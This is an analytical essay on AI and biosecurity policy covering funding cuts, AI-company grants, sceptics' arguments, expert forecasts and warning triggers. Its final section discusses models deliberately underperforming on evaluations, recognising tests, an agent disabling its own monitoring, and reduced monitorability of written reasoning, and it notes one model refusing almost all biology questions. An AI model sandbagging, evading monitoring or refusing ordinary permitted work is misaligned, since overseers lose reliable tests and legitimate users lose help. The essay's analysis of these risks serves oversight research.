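The Belfer Center found that large cuts to federal public health funding had also weakened state and local surveillance, which was already limited. An opinion article in Infection Control Today (2026) describes halted CDC databases. It also notes the contradiction in an administration treating the COVID-19 virus as engineered while reducing the country's defences against engineered viruses.

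Trump's AI Action Plan, with its biosecurity section, came out only weeks before the August announcement, which fits the diversion argument, but none of the explanations given for the cuts involves AI. HHS said that mRNA vaccines were ineffective against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and influenza. The decision also followed months of pressure from anti-vaccine activists, according to the Star Tribune's *RFK Jr. announces end to some mRNA contracts*. Outside the United States, Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries, and its partner CEPI, which funds vaccine development, blame donors for cutting aid in favour of conventional military spending.

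AI-related biosecurity programmes would also have much more funding if the government had moved the vaccine money into them. H.R. 3029, the bill on voluntary screening standards, would give NIST $25 million over five years, about 2% to 4% of what HHS cancelled. The White House screening policy guarantees NIST no money.

Part of the problem is an older cycle, described by the Belfer Center, in which spending rises during a crisis and falls afterwards. Between 2021 and 2024 the government spent about $500 million on wastewater monitoring, which came to cover a little under half the population. All the setup money came from emergency funding, and the system has never had a permanent budget. It would probably have lost funding after COVID-19 even without the attention to AI.

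Attention to AI therefore probably did not cause the cuts, though it may have made them easier to defend. An administration accused of neglecting pandemics can point to its DNA screening policy, which costs the federal government little. Mehta and Hopkins attribute the political momentum behind screening to bipartisan security concerns, industry support and past incidents. There is currently much less agreement about vaccines. AI-related policy could plausibly do harm in this way, but it would take evidence from inside the administration to show that anyone traded general defences for screening.

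In July 2026 Greg Burel, a former director of the Strategic National Stockpile, complained in *It's time to take bioweapons seriously* (Burel, 2026) that bioweapons were getting public attention while the country remained largely unprepared. He asked Congress to renew the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act and fund the stockpile and BARDA. But Congress had not passed a screening mandate or a law on testing AI models either, so AI had hardly displaced preparedness on its agenda.

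### AI as an argument for general defences

Concern about AI can also help these defences, because it gives their supporters a new argument. The Belfer Center's August 2026 programme is the most detailed example. Only six of the 22 main recommendations in its executive summary concern prevention. The others mostly cover detection, tracing an attack to its source, response and recovery.

The Belfer Center proposes a Biological Early Warning Trust Fund to end the cycle of crisis spending. Congress would give it mandatory funding outside the annual budget process. Agencies could sign five- to ten-year contracts, and emergency money would be released automatically once an outbreak passed a set level. The Center also wants all wastewater sites to use metagenomic sequencing within five years.

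Another proposal is a National Strategic Bio Readiness Reserve, modelled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. Under that programme, American airlines have agreed since 1951 to provide aircraft and crews to the military in emergencies, in return for guaranteed business in normal times. The military has called on them three times. Biotechnology companies would promise factory space, computing power and other capacity on similar terms. The government would not have to own the factories or guess years ahead which drug to stockpile.

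In 2021 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense published an Apollo Program for Biodefense with 15 technology priorities, including widespread genetic sequencing and digital surveillance of pathogens. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) adds AI as the sixteenth and describes it as a way to strengthen the other 15. Of the six investments it lists for AI, three mainly support defence: surveillance, medical research and forensics. The others are tracing AI-generated designs, testing models before release, and improving screening at DNA suppliers and automated laboratories.

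The commission remained interested in ordinary preparedness. Participants at its April 2026 meeting in Michigan called for stable public health support, according to the Ford School's *National biodefense leaders call for coordination and stable public health support* (2026). But adding a sixteenth priority without new funding could leave less money for the other 15.

*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes RAND's nine measures against AI-enabled attacks, in which public health preparedness counts as deterrence. An attacker who expects doctors to contain an outbreak quickly has less to gain from starting one. This may deter a government seeking a military advantage, but it is less likely to deter an apocalyptic group. Preparedness would still reduce the damage if such a group attacked.

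None of these recommendations has reversed the cuts. In another paper, the Belfer Center recommends securing mRNA vaccine manufacturing capacity through government-backed partnerships, nearly the opposite of what HHS did in 2025. The AI argument has persuaded policy experts more than it has persuaded the people who control the health budget.

### What AI companies pay for

AI companies and their charities have put real money into defence, although the headline figures overstate how much reaches general defences.

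| Source and recipient | Amount | What reaches general defences |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation to SecureBio | $17.2 million | All of it, for detecting outbreaks |
| OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience grants | More than $130 million | An unknown share |
| Investment round in Red Queen Bio, led by OpenAI | $15 million from all investors | Unclear |
| OpenAI and Anthropic to Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab | Up to £200 million | Computing power, credits and technical help |

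The SecureBio grant is the clearest case of a general defence being funded because of concern about AI. SecureBio will use it to cut the time between collecting a sample and getting a usable result from 14 days to three, and to collect nasal swabs in three more cities. The grant is five times the $3.43 million that the same detection project received in February 2025, according to Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness"*. It is still small for a national system. If the government spread its $500 million for wastewater monitoring evenly over four years, it spent about seven times the amount of the grant each year. SecureBio expects that protecting a whole country would need far more money.

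The $130 million covers four areas: biology, hacking, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba described these grants as close to final but did not say how much each area would receive. He promised to favour biological defences that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and indoor air cleaning. The foundation also expects to invest more than $1 billion across several programmes in the following year, and eventually $25 billion in AI resilience and medical research. Even a few per cent of the $25 billion would transform the small field of clean air and protective equipment, but the foundation has not promised it that share.

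Red Queen Bio is a start-up that tries to keep defences growing at least as fast as AI-enabled threats. The Star's *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI had backed Valthos, which makes biosecurity software, a month before it backed Red Queen Bio. Unlike grant-makers, investors hope to profit, so they favour products with paying customers and may never fund clean air in schools or spare hospital beds.

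OpenAI also pays for vetted developers to use its biology model in work on early warning, diagnostics and vaccines, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*. This helps teams that need help with analysis much more than laboratories that cannot afford sequencing supplies.

AI companies' funding for biological defences could also weaken the pressure on them to make their models safer. Executives may point to grants for outbreak detection when critics ask why a new model is so capable in virology. Yet refusing the money would leave people less protected from natural outbreaks and from attackers using other companies' models, so it is better to accept it and keep demanding safeguards.

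### Using AI to build defences

Some specialists think discussion of AI and biosecurity focuses too much on how AI might help attackers. Edward You, who represented the FBI in work on the 2010 DNA screening guidance, argues in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that the ways AI can help biosecurity deserve at least as much attention as the threats.

AI is most obviously useful where there is too much data for people to read. A national network that sequenced all the genetic material in sewage would need software to learn what is normal in each place and flag anything unusual. AI could also help investigators work out whether someone engineered a pathogen, and help scientists choose which vaccine designs to test. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes work of this kind, along with better respiratory protection and clean-air technology.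 It accepts that many biological threats have causes unrelated to AI, and that progress depends on laboratories, manufacturing and hospitals, which a model cannot replace.

Scharfman and Strahle are less optimistic that defences will keep up with attacks. They argue that AI helps attackers faster than it helps defenders, since better software can spread almost at once while installing air filters and building factories takes years. The argument is persuasive for physical defences, though attackers also have to do physical work. It implies that governments should start building these defences soon, before they know how much AI will help attackers.

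The Livermore laboratory's security research centre reports that the workshop's participants judged that most of the technology for a strong defence already existed, but nobody had combined it into a working system (CGSR, 2026). If they are right, better AI is not the main thing missing, and a government that buys AI tools without paying for the rest of the system will gain little.

### Accidents in the shadow of misuse

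In GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman argue that work on AI and biology has concentrated largely on deliberate misuse and should pay more attention to accidents. Accidents have long caused harm in legitimate laboratories and in secret weapons programmes. Even if the accident rate per experiment stays the same, AI may increase the total number of accidents by allowing more people to do more advanced experiments.

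Sudarshan and Hersman are particularly concerned about hobbyists, poorly funded laboratories and newcomers who handle dangerous materials without proper safety systems. Most mean no harm, so a filter that looks for malicious requests may miss them. They propose four first steps:

- Require evidence of good biosafety before giving users access to AI models with high-risk biological abilities.
- Create a central register of accidents and near misses involving AI and biology.
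- Have insurers, grantmakers and investors check biosafety standards before they commit money.
- Set containment standards for laboratories that run experiments automatically, including conditions under which the machines must stop.

The first step is attractive because AI companies already vet biologists who want fewer restrictions, and could ask about laboratory safety in the same application. It would not reach anyone using a freely downloadable model. The register could show whether AI is causing more accidents, which so far is only a prediction. Sudarshan and Hersman do not want biosafety to replace measures against deliberate attacks, since accidents, though more common, are usually less severe. They complain that the new field of AI and biology neglects biosafety, but this does not show that older biosafety programmes lost money to AI.

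### Which measures depend on the AI threat

How far a measure's value depends on AI helping attackers varies a great deal.

| Dependence on the AI threat | Measures |
|---|---|
| Depends on it | Testing AI models for biological misuse, filtering chatbots' answers, tracing AI-generated designs, restricting hazardous training data |
| Does not depend on it | Clean indoor air, protective equipment, hospital readiness, ordinary disease reporting, basic laboratory safety |
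| Useful anyway, but more urgent because of AI | DNA order screening, metagenomic surveillance, tracing the source of an outbreak, fast vaccine development, safety standards for automated laboratories |

If AI turns out to give attackers little help, most of the effort on measures in the top row will have provided little protection, but the other measures would still be worth having. A government unsure about the threat therefore has good reason to fund the measures in the bottom two rows first.

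That does not mean it should abandon the measures in the table's top row to pay for vaccines. Companies pay for most of the testing and filtering of their own models, so dropping those measures would free little public money. It would free some virologists, though, who could work on almost any other measure in the table.

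## Whether disputed AI claims endanger the case for biosecurity

Hospital readiness and DNA screening would be worth having even if AI gave attackers no help, but they could lose support if advocates justify them mainly as defenses against AI-assisted attacks. Suppose advocates tell lawmakers and scientists that biosecurity is urgent because chatbots will soon help people make biological weapons. If later studies find that the help is small, or years pass without an attack, those listeners may decide that the advocates exaggerated and discount their advice on natural pandemics and laboratory accidents too.

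Support for biosecurity could suffer if AI warnings turn out to be false alarms, if biosecurity becomes associated with AI companies and AI politics, or if governments repeal AI policies that also contain biosecurity measures. Some early claims were strong enough to invite a backlash. *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, cites Vice President Kamala Harris's warning that AI-enabled bioweapons "could endanger the very existence of humanity".

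### False alarms

The Iraq war is a discouraging precedent. April Arnold and Al Mauroni, who have long worked on arms control and on chemical and biological defence, argue in *Possible Is Not Plausible* (2026) that American policymakers put the whole subject of unconventional weapons behind them after the 2003 invasion revealed none. Russia, Syria and North Korea kept developing and using such weapons, with little review by US leaders. Arnold and Mauroni think hypothetical AI scenarios are now crowding out attention to current threats, such as Russia's use of a chemical agent in Ukraine. They warn that confusing the possible with the plausible could erode public trust in technology companies.

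The comparison with Iraq has limits. Officials said Iraq had particular weapons, and inspectors could search for them and find none. No inspection could refute the claim that AI makes an attack more likely, so any disappointment would probably lead to a slow loss of interest rather than a scandal.

Forecasts with dates are the easiest to discredit. Amodei's 2023 warning to senators applied only if developers added no safeguards, and it covered the next two to three years, a period that ended in July 2026. Developers had added safeguards by then, so the forecast can't fairly be judged right or wrong, but a senator who remembers only the deadline may think it was wrong.

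False alarms have already undermined trust in one biosecurity programme, BioWatch, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The programme's air sensors often reacted to naturally occurring microbes.

Critics have also used a change of tone about AI to argue against regulation. In April 2024 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, published *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats Is a Lesson*. It contrasts RAND's initial warning with a RAND planning exercise a year later, which found no significant effect of AI, and presents the change as a lesson about regulating too early. The exercise was too small to show that chatbots were harmless, but the contrast made the earlier warning look rash.

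### Association and repeal

Biosecurity warnings can also lose credibility because of who repeats them. In September 2026 the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina asked whether talk of AI threatening humanity was accurate, a ploy to raise a company's value before a stock market listing, or a distraction from other complaints about AI. She guessed that the truth was somewhere in the middle (*What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity*, Portside, 2026, reprinted from her newsletter). Jetelina explains public health to a general audience, so her suspicion deserves attention from anyone who wants public support for biosecurity.

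Evidence about biology can become part of an argument about AI companies. Anthropic's disclosure of five cases of possible misuse "added fuel" to the debate over slowing AI, as Kaelber writes in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026). People who oppose a slowdown then have a reason to dismiss the cases, whatever they show about research on dangerous viruses.

Such divisions may have made COVID-19 deadlier. An October 2025 biosecurity report from the Hoover Institution cites a study of 165 European regions, which found that excess deaths in the first wave of the pandemic were consistently higher where supporters and opponents of the government differed most in political trust. This correlation does not prove that the division caused the deaths, but people could plausibly ignore health advice that they associate with the other side.

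Biosecurity policies can also be undone without anyone changing their mind about biology. DNA screening lost its clear legal basis when Trump repealed Biden's AI order, although both parties supported screening. A separate screening law would have prevented that, but more careful claims about uplift would not have.

### The sceptics' case

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has collected oral histories of Cold War weapons programmes, makes the fullest case that hands-on skill is the real barrier. Since the 1980s, she points out, people have said that one new technology after another would let untrained groups make biological weapons, including DNA synthesis, the gene-editing tool CRISPR and now AI. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she argues that weapons programmes struggled to build up tacit knowledge and coordinate the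 many stages of the work, and that lack of access to technology rarely held them back.

Her main example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. A Russian institute designed it and sent extensive written protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which still needed five years to produce the weapon. The factory's staff could not fill gaps in their knowledge until the original scientists came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the site took three years of experiments. A novice using a chatbot's instructions should have more trouble than these trained staff, who had the full instructions.

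Some tacit knowledge also belongs to a team rather than any one member, and tends to disappear when the team breaks up. A chatbot cannot learn this knowledge from text, because nobody wrote it down. In *Bio hazards* (2026), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that people who need a model's help won't know when its advice is wrong.

Anthropic's own tests partly support her. Experts with doctorates who used its models worked faster and wrote better protocols for complex virology than those who had only the internet, but every protocol contained a critical error that would have made the experiment fail. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* points out that AI design tools face a similar limit because their users still need repeated real-world testing.

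Sceptics also object to the early evidence because the MIT classroom exercise did not compare AI with the internet. At the end of 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* concluded that no study with such a comparison had found a statistically significant increase in risk. The strongest warnings therefore came before the better studies, which did not confirm them.

Companies and campaigners have reasons to sound alarmed even when the evidence is disputed. A model that could help make a weapon should also be good at helping to make a drug, so a company's warning about weapons can also advertise its model's usefulness for making drugs. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera argues that the people who know the risks best mostly work in laboratories and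 government and don't write about them publicly. Advocacy groups write about them instead, and they have incentives to emphasize worst cases.

The last sceptical argument is that biological attacks are very rare. Olvera counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. Her interviewees think biological weapons are bad for almost any purpose, because attackers cannot time them, aim them or easily protect their own side. AI also makes bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier to plan, so it may not make biological weapons more attractive by comparison.

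### Replies to the sceptics

Nobody knows why biological attacks are so rare. Buchanan and colleagues report that participants in the Livermore workshop found no good explanation. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Steph Batalis of Georgetown University says there have been fewer than a couple of dozen attacks, too few to show whether a lack of knowledge or something else stops people.

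The two main sceptical arguments also have different implications. One is that attackers lack the skill, which implies that anything that really supplies it is dangerous. The other is that almost nobody with the skill wants to attack, in which case the danger depends on how many more people acquire it. Amodei makes this second point when he warns that AI could give expert ability to malicious people who are otherwise average. If, hypothetically, one person in a million would attempt an attack, a group of 10,000 capable people would have about a 1% chance of including one, while a group of ten million would include ten on average.

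Experts disagree about how many people could already misuse viral genomes. When Olvera asked two of them how many Americans have the resources to do so, one estimated 6,000 to 10,000 in universities alone, and the other estimated 40 to 70. They disagreed mainly about how hard one laboratory step is and whether colleagues would notice someone working at night. Neither question is about AI, so better tests of chatbots won't settle their disagreement.

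The Soviet example also has a weakness, because the factory at Stepnogorsk was trying to produce a weapon in quantity for an army. Someone trying to start an epidemic might need only a much smaller amount of a contagious virus, although they would still need most of the laboratory skill. Jasper Götting of SecureBio suspects that some of what scientists call tacit knowledge is scattered information that people can connect only through experience. A model may be able to connect it without that experience. That would explain how models outscore virologists at troubleshooting, but it doesn't show that a novice could use their answers.

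Self-interest explains only some of the companies' behaviour. Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions on Claude Fable 5 while promoting the model for drug discovery, which undercut its own marketing. Exaggeration probably arises more often when the public misreads a company's cautious wording, since "we cannot rule out that this model helps novices" is easily taken to mean "this model helps novices".

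The evidence has also become stronger since 2024, though unevenly. AI greatly helped novices with written and computer-based biology, but it gave no clear benefit in Active Site's laboratory trial. Citing only the written work, as an advocate might, omits the laboratory result that sceptics consider most important. Sceptics who rely on a comparison from 2024 are using outdated evidence.

Advocates can also argue that governments should act before they have proof. Governments already prepare for other disasters whose timing they can't predict, and in this case conclusive proof may be impossible to obtain before an attack. *Bio hazards* explains that an experiment to make components of a biological weapon would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, even if its purpose were to measure how much AI helps. A Microsoft team designed 76,000 altered sequences to test DNA suppliers' screening,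 but made none of them after a warning that others might interpret doing so as pursuing bioweapons.

This argument works best for cheap measures with other benefits. It would not justify every restriction that someone can connect to a frightening scenario, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right that exaggerated threats can lead to expensive and ineffective programmes. She cites several biosecurity projects set up after 11 September 2001. She wants researchers to observe how working scientists use AI before governments write rules for it, and in the meantime she recommends export controls and inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention.

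The case for DNA screening does not depend on AI. David Manheim, whom Transformer also interviewed, says that the "vast majority" of what would reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI. Advocates who argue for screening without relying on AI have little to lose if AI turns out to give little help to people trying to make biological weapons.

### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to quantify the disagreement in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Of the experts, 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first without conditions and then assuming that AI had reached particular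 abilities. The table gives the experts' median estimates.

| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on SecureBio's virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% |

The model safeguards in the last row include protection against jailbreaks. Together with screening, they would remove about 90% of the increase. The generalists gave similar answers about AI's effect.

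Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. A second survey gives reason to doubt that the yearly risk is now 1.5% as a result.

After o3 had passed that level, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The respondents' median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the question now also covered outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two surveys had different respondents, and some of the 77 may not have known about o3's result. Still, the experts in the first survey may have overestimated how much a high exam score would matter.

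The second survey's respondents also predicted the results of Active Site's laboratory trial. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI would complete the three central tasks, but 5.2% did. Virologists expected 40% and superforecasters, who were closest, expected 16%, although the differences between the groups could be due to chance. Across the two surveys, experts underestimated how quickly AI would improve at virology questions and overestimated how much it would help a beginner in a laboratory.

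Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%. An informed audience ought to respond to a disappointing result with a modest revision like this one, but politicians and voters might react more strongly.

The forecasts also show why the absence of an attack is weak evidence that the warnings were wrong. If the annual risk of such an epidemic is 0.3%, the chance of ten years without one is about 97%. If the annual risk is 1.5%, the chance is still about 86%. Advocates would do well to explain this now, because it will sound like an excuse if they first raise it after a decade without an attack.

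### Whether trust has suffered

There is little evidence so far that disputed AI claims have damaged trust in biosecurity. Arnold and Mauroni, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Olvera all criticise exaggeration, but none cites a poll or a statement by a member of Congress showing that the field has lost support because of it. Participants at the Livermore workshop thought the loss of public and political trust in public health had accelerated, but they did not attribute this to AI.

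Political attention to the overlap of AI and biology has grown. The workshop's participants described it as a "boutique issue" two years earlier and as "center stage" in March 2026. Four months later, the House passed a bill on screening standards. In November 2026, the Congressional Research Service told lawmakers that AI-generated designs might not work and might present no real risk, but still listed compulsory screening among their options. Because Congress has heard about this uncertainty, it has less reason to feel deceived if uplift turns out to be small.

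Attention does not guarantee lasting support, however. Arnold and Mauroni observe that the Pentagon's budget for chemical and biological defence has stayed roughly flat for 20 years, despite repeated public alarm about Iraq and Syria. Quite a few scientists also think current measures are enough and are unconvinced that AI requires new rules, according to *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition. They may still trust the rest of biosecurity despite their scepticism about AI.

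### Agreeing on triggers in advance

The triggers that Panjabi proposed in October 2026, each an observable warning sign with an agreed response, offer one way to protect credibility.

Panjabi thinks most readers of Anthropic's five cases concluded either that AI had made biological weapons frighteningly accessible, or that the safeguards had worked and there was nothing to worry about. A government can't work out what to do from either conclusion. Bill Gates warned in 2026 that AI had crossed a threshold in its ability to support a biological attack. Panjabi agrees, but says nothing followed because nobody had decided in advance what should happen at that point.

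Triggers restrain both the people who give warnings and the people who receive them. In the Cambodian bird flu case, having a trigger let Panjabi advise against alarming the president without seeming complacent. Advocates who say in advance what evidence would justify alarm can also admit that it has not appeared yet without abandoning their case.

The triggers need more exact wording before they can settle disputes over AI claims. The first is evidence that AI has helped someone without advanced training solve laboratory problems that used to need an expert. An advocate could say this condition was met when novices using AI outscored virologists on a written test. A sceptic could reply that the laboratory trial showed the opposite, and the current wording would let both go on claiming to be right.

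Parry and colleagues asked survey respondents to estimate the yearly risk if a repeat of Active Site's trial found that 25% of novices with AI completed the central tasks, compared with 5% of those without it. The median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. Governments could adopt a result of that kind as a trigger and agree on the response before anyone knows the outcome. They would also have to agree on how large a trial must be, since the first one was too small to detect a modest effect. Active Site planned to publish a follow-up trial in late 2026, and respondents who had seen the first results expected only about 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a repeat that year.

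## What AI safety gains and loses from its focus on biology

In 2023 Dario Amodei told senators that work on biological misuse would serve as practice for more abstract dangers, such as loss of control. More than three years of that practice have brought AI safety political support and useful methods, but many of the methods assume that the danger comes from a person using the model and work poorly if it comes from the model itself.

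### What biology has brought to AI safety

Officials already know why biological weapons are dangerous, so AI safety groups don't have to explain it at length. After Anthropic disclosed its five cases of possible misuse, Representative Greg Casar complained that the country was "counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction", according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Report Says Company Blocked Possible Use of AI Model* (2026). The cases gave Casar, who wants to ban superintelligent AI, a concrete example of what can go wrong when companies police themselves, though they are not evidence that a superintelligent system would escape control.

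AI safety has also gained experts from biosecurity who have experience in national security. For example, Raj Panjabi, a former senior White House biosecurity official, wants independent testing of AI models before release, as many AI safety groups do.

Biological weapons worry members of both parties. A Republican and a Democratic senator introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which covers loss of control over AI as well as biological weapons, but Congress has not passed it.

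The case for testing models before release has survived changes of government too. OpenAI's and Anthropic's testing agreements with the US institute, for example, outlasted the Biden administration.

The most practical gain is a threshold that a company can test against. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) but not new ones (CB-2). Anthropic later ran an exercise in which people used Claude Mythos 5.2 on difficult research tasks, one of them about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

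In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with that decision but asks what higher number would have changed it. This is a fair complaint, because a threshold without a published pass mark still lets the company decide, after seeing the results, whether the model has crossed it.

### Dangerous users and dangerous models

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable's biology and cybersecurity safeguards are meant to guard against misuse. They change which requests the model will help with, but not how it behaves when nobody has asked for anything harmful. A biology filter would not catch an AI agent that disabled its own monitoring while fixing an ordinary software bug.

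Low test scores also mean different things for the two dangers. If a model does badly on a virology exam even after evaluators have tried hard to get its best performance, it probably can't help an attacker much. But a model that acted against its overseers might do badly on purpose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, therefore has to argue that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities before relying on their test results. It then argues that known faults would do little harm, that severe unknown ones are unlikely, and that monitoring and other measures would probably limit the damage from most of what remains. Anthropic concedes that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

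Biosecurity depends on this work as well, since a model that hid its abilities could hide them on a virology exam.

Evidence about loss of control has also come from outside biology, in forms that biology evaluations would not detect. In 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It attributed this to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. In September OpenAI reported a substantial decline in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its written reasoning, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026).

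Some researchers are trying to measure loss of control more directly. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) proposes scoring a model on several factors and multiplying the scores. For example, hypothetical scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 would give 0.04, so strong control in one area can keep the overall risk low even if the model is very capable. Across models and scenarios, the framework's scores correlated with risk at 0.57. This correlation is promising for research but much too weak for deciding whether a company should release a model.

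### How much space each risk gets

System cards, the safety documents that companies publish with new models, give some idea of how developers divide their attention. The table compares three from late 2026. The Claude Opus 5.5 row counts sentences about each risk in Anthropic's summary of its Responsible Scaling Policy evaluations. The GPT-6.2 row counts headings in the assessment of dangerous capabilities in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The Mythos 5.2 row counts headings in Mowshowitz's coverage of the card's biology section and alignment chapter. The units differ, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

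| System card | Unit | Biological and chemical risk | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Sentences in the summary | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-6.2 | Headings in the capability assessment | 4 | 0, though 3 concern AI self-improvement |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Headings in Mowshowitz's review | 1 | 19 |

Companies give more space to biology where they decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and more to loss of control where they describe how the model behaves. Mowshowitz's row probably exaggerates the difference, because he focuses on what is new, but page counts also show that companies write a lot about alignment. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the chapters on alignment and monitoring fill about 50 pages before the chapter on capability thresholds begins. The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August risk report is more than 65 pages long.

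Companies publish long discussions of loss of control, but these seldom lead to a decision as definite as activating stronger biological safeguards. That is a better criticism than saying companies neglect the subject. The discussions are long partly because no simple test exists that could settle the matter.

Companies have also explained their reasoning about biology more fully than about some other risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 25% for developing and publishing threat models, which describe how each risk could lead to harm. It found some indication of OpenAI's reasoning about biological threats, which the company divides into five stages, but too little detail. OpenAI described no such threat models for the risks it was still researching.

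### Competition for staff and attention

Work on biology probably draws few specialists away from research on loss of control, because a virologist can't easily do the work of someone who studies a model's internals. The time evaluators get with a finished model before its release is scarcer. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, gave OpenAI its first findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. Evaluators of other risks also need time before release, and the developer's staff have to support all of them.

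Political attention is harder to measure, but by 2026 biology was not drawing it away from cyber risk. Trump's June order on advanced AI focused on hacking, and a break-in by OpenAI's agents led the company to rewrite its safety rules.

Biological risks sometimes get less attention than other AI risks. Most press coverage of Anthropic's August risk report led with the higher misalignment rating, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report also disclosed that for eleven months Anthropic had not run its biological weapons filters on contractors' conversations with its models, which The Next Web considered more serious.

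There is a stronger case that AI safety has neglected concentration of power, the danger that a government or company could use AI to gain lasting power over everyone else. Neither OpenAI's governance framework nor Anthropic's policy proposal lists this danger, according to the Congressional Research Service's summaries. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about another developer's model, also omits it from its four risk categories, which are biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks.

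Yet Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, names a version of this danger as his main concern. He fears that authoritarian governments will use AI to gain permanent military superiority or repress their own people. He proposes restricting chip sales to China and stopping large-scale distillation, not testing models for the danger. A capability test can show what a model can do, but not who will control it or how they will use it. A field that learned to work through tests and thresholds is therefore likely to give this danger too little attention.

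### The dispute over open-weight models

Amodei was responding to an argument about open-weight models. In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese ones. Nvidia, the chipmaker, organised an open letter defending open weights. OpenAI and Google signed it a few days after it came out, but Anthropic did not, according to *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026).

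Biological risk had by then become a leading argument for limiting open-weight models. Kim's *The Open-Weight Problem* (2026) is an explainer for policy staff who kept hearing about open-weight AI in conversations about biosecurity. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, a policy paper announced in the same newsletter, covers several consequences of Chinese open-weight models but presents biosecurity as the main concern.

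Developers can't monitor or recall an open model. This matters for hacking too, but it seems worse in biology, where defence is so slow. Amodei fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. He therefore rejects the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

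In the post, which Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei denies having advocated a ban on open-weight models. He calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good, and points out that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop an attacker. He instead wants governments to require that all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks. The tests would have to be global to work, and Amodei thinks China might cooperate on preventing AI-enabled biological weapons because preventing them is in its interest too.

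Critics suspect a commercial motive. Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, and the rest of Masnick's headline accuses it of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. Stokel-Walker (2026) observed in November, in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, that large American developers were warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models were eroding their commercial advantage.

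The charge is only partly right. Amodei opposes the ban that would most obviously have protected Anthropic from competition, and his tests would apply to Anthropic's own models. But applying the same test to every model could still favour closed developers. If a closed model and an open model could both help a novice make a weapon, the closed developer could pass by adding filters and monitoring users, while the open developer may have no lasting safeguard to offer. The difference in treatment would reflect a real difference in risk, but it would also be worth a lot of money to closed developers, which is a good reason for someone other than the companies to write the test.

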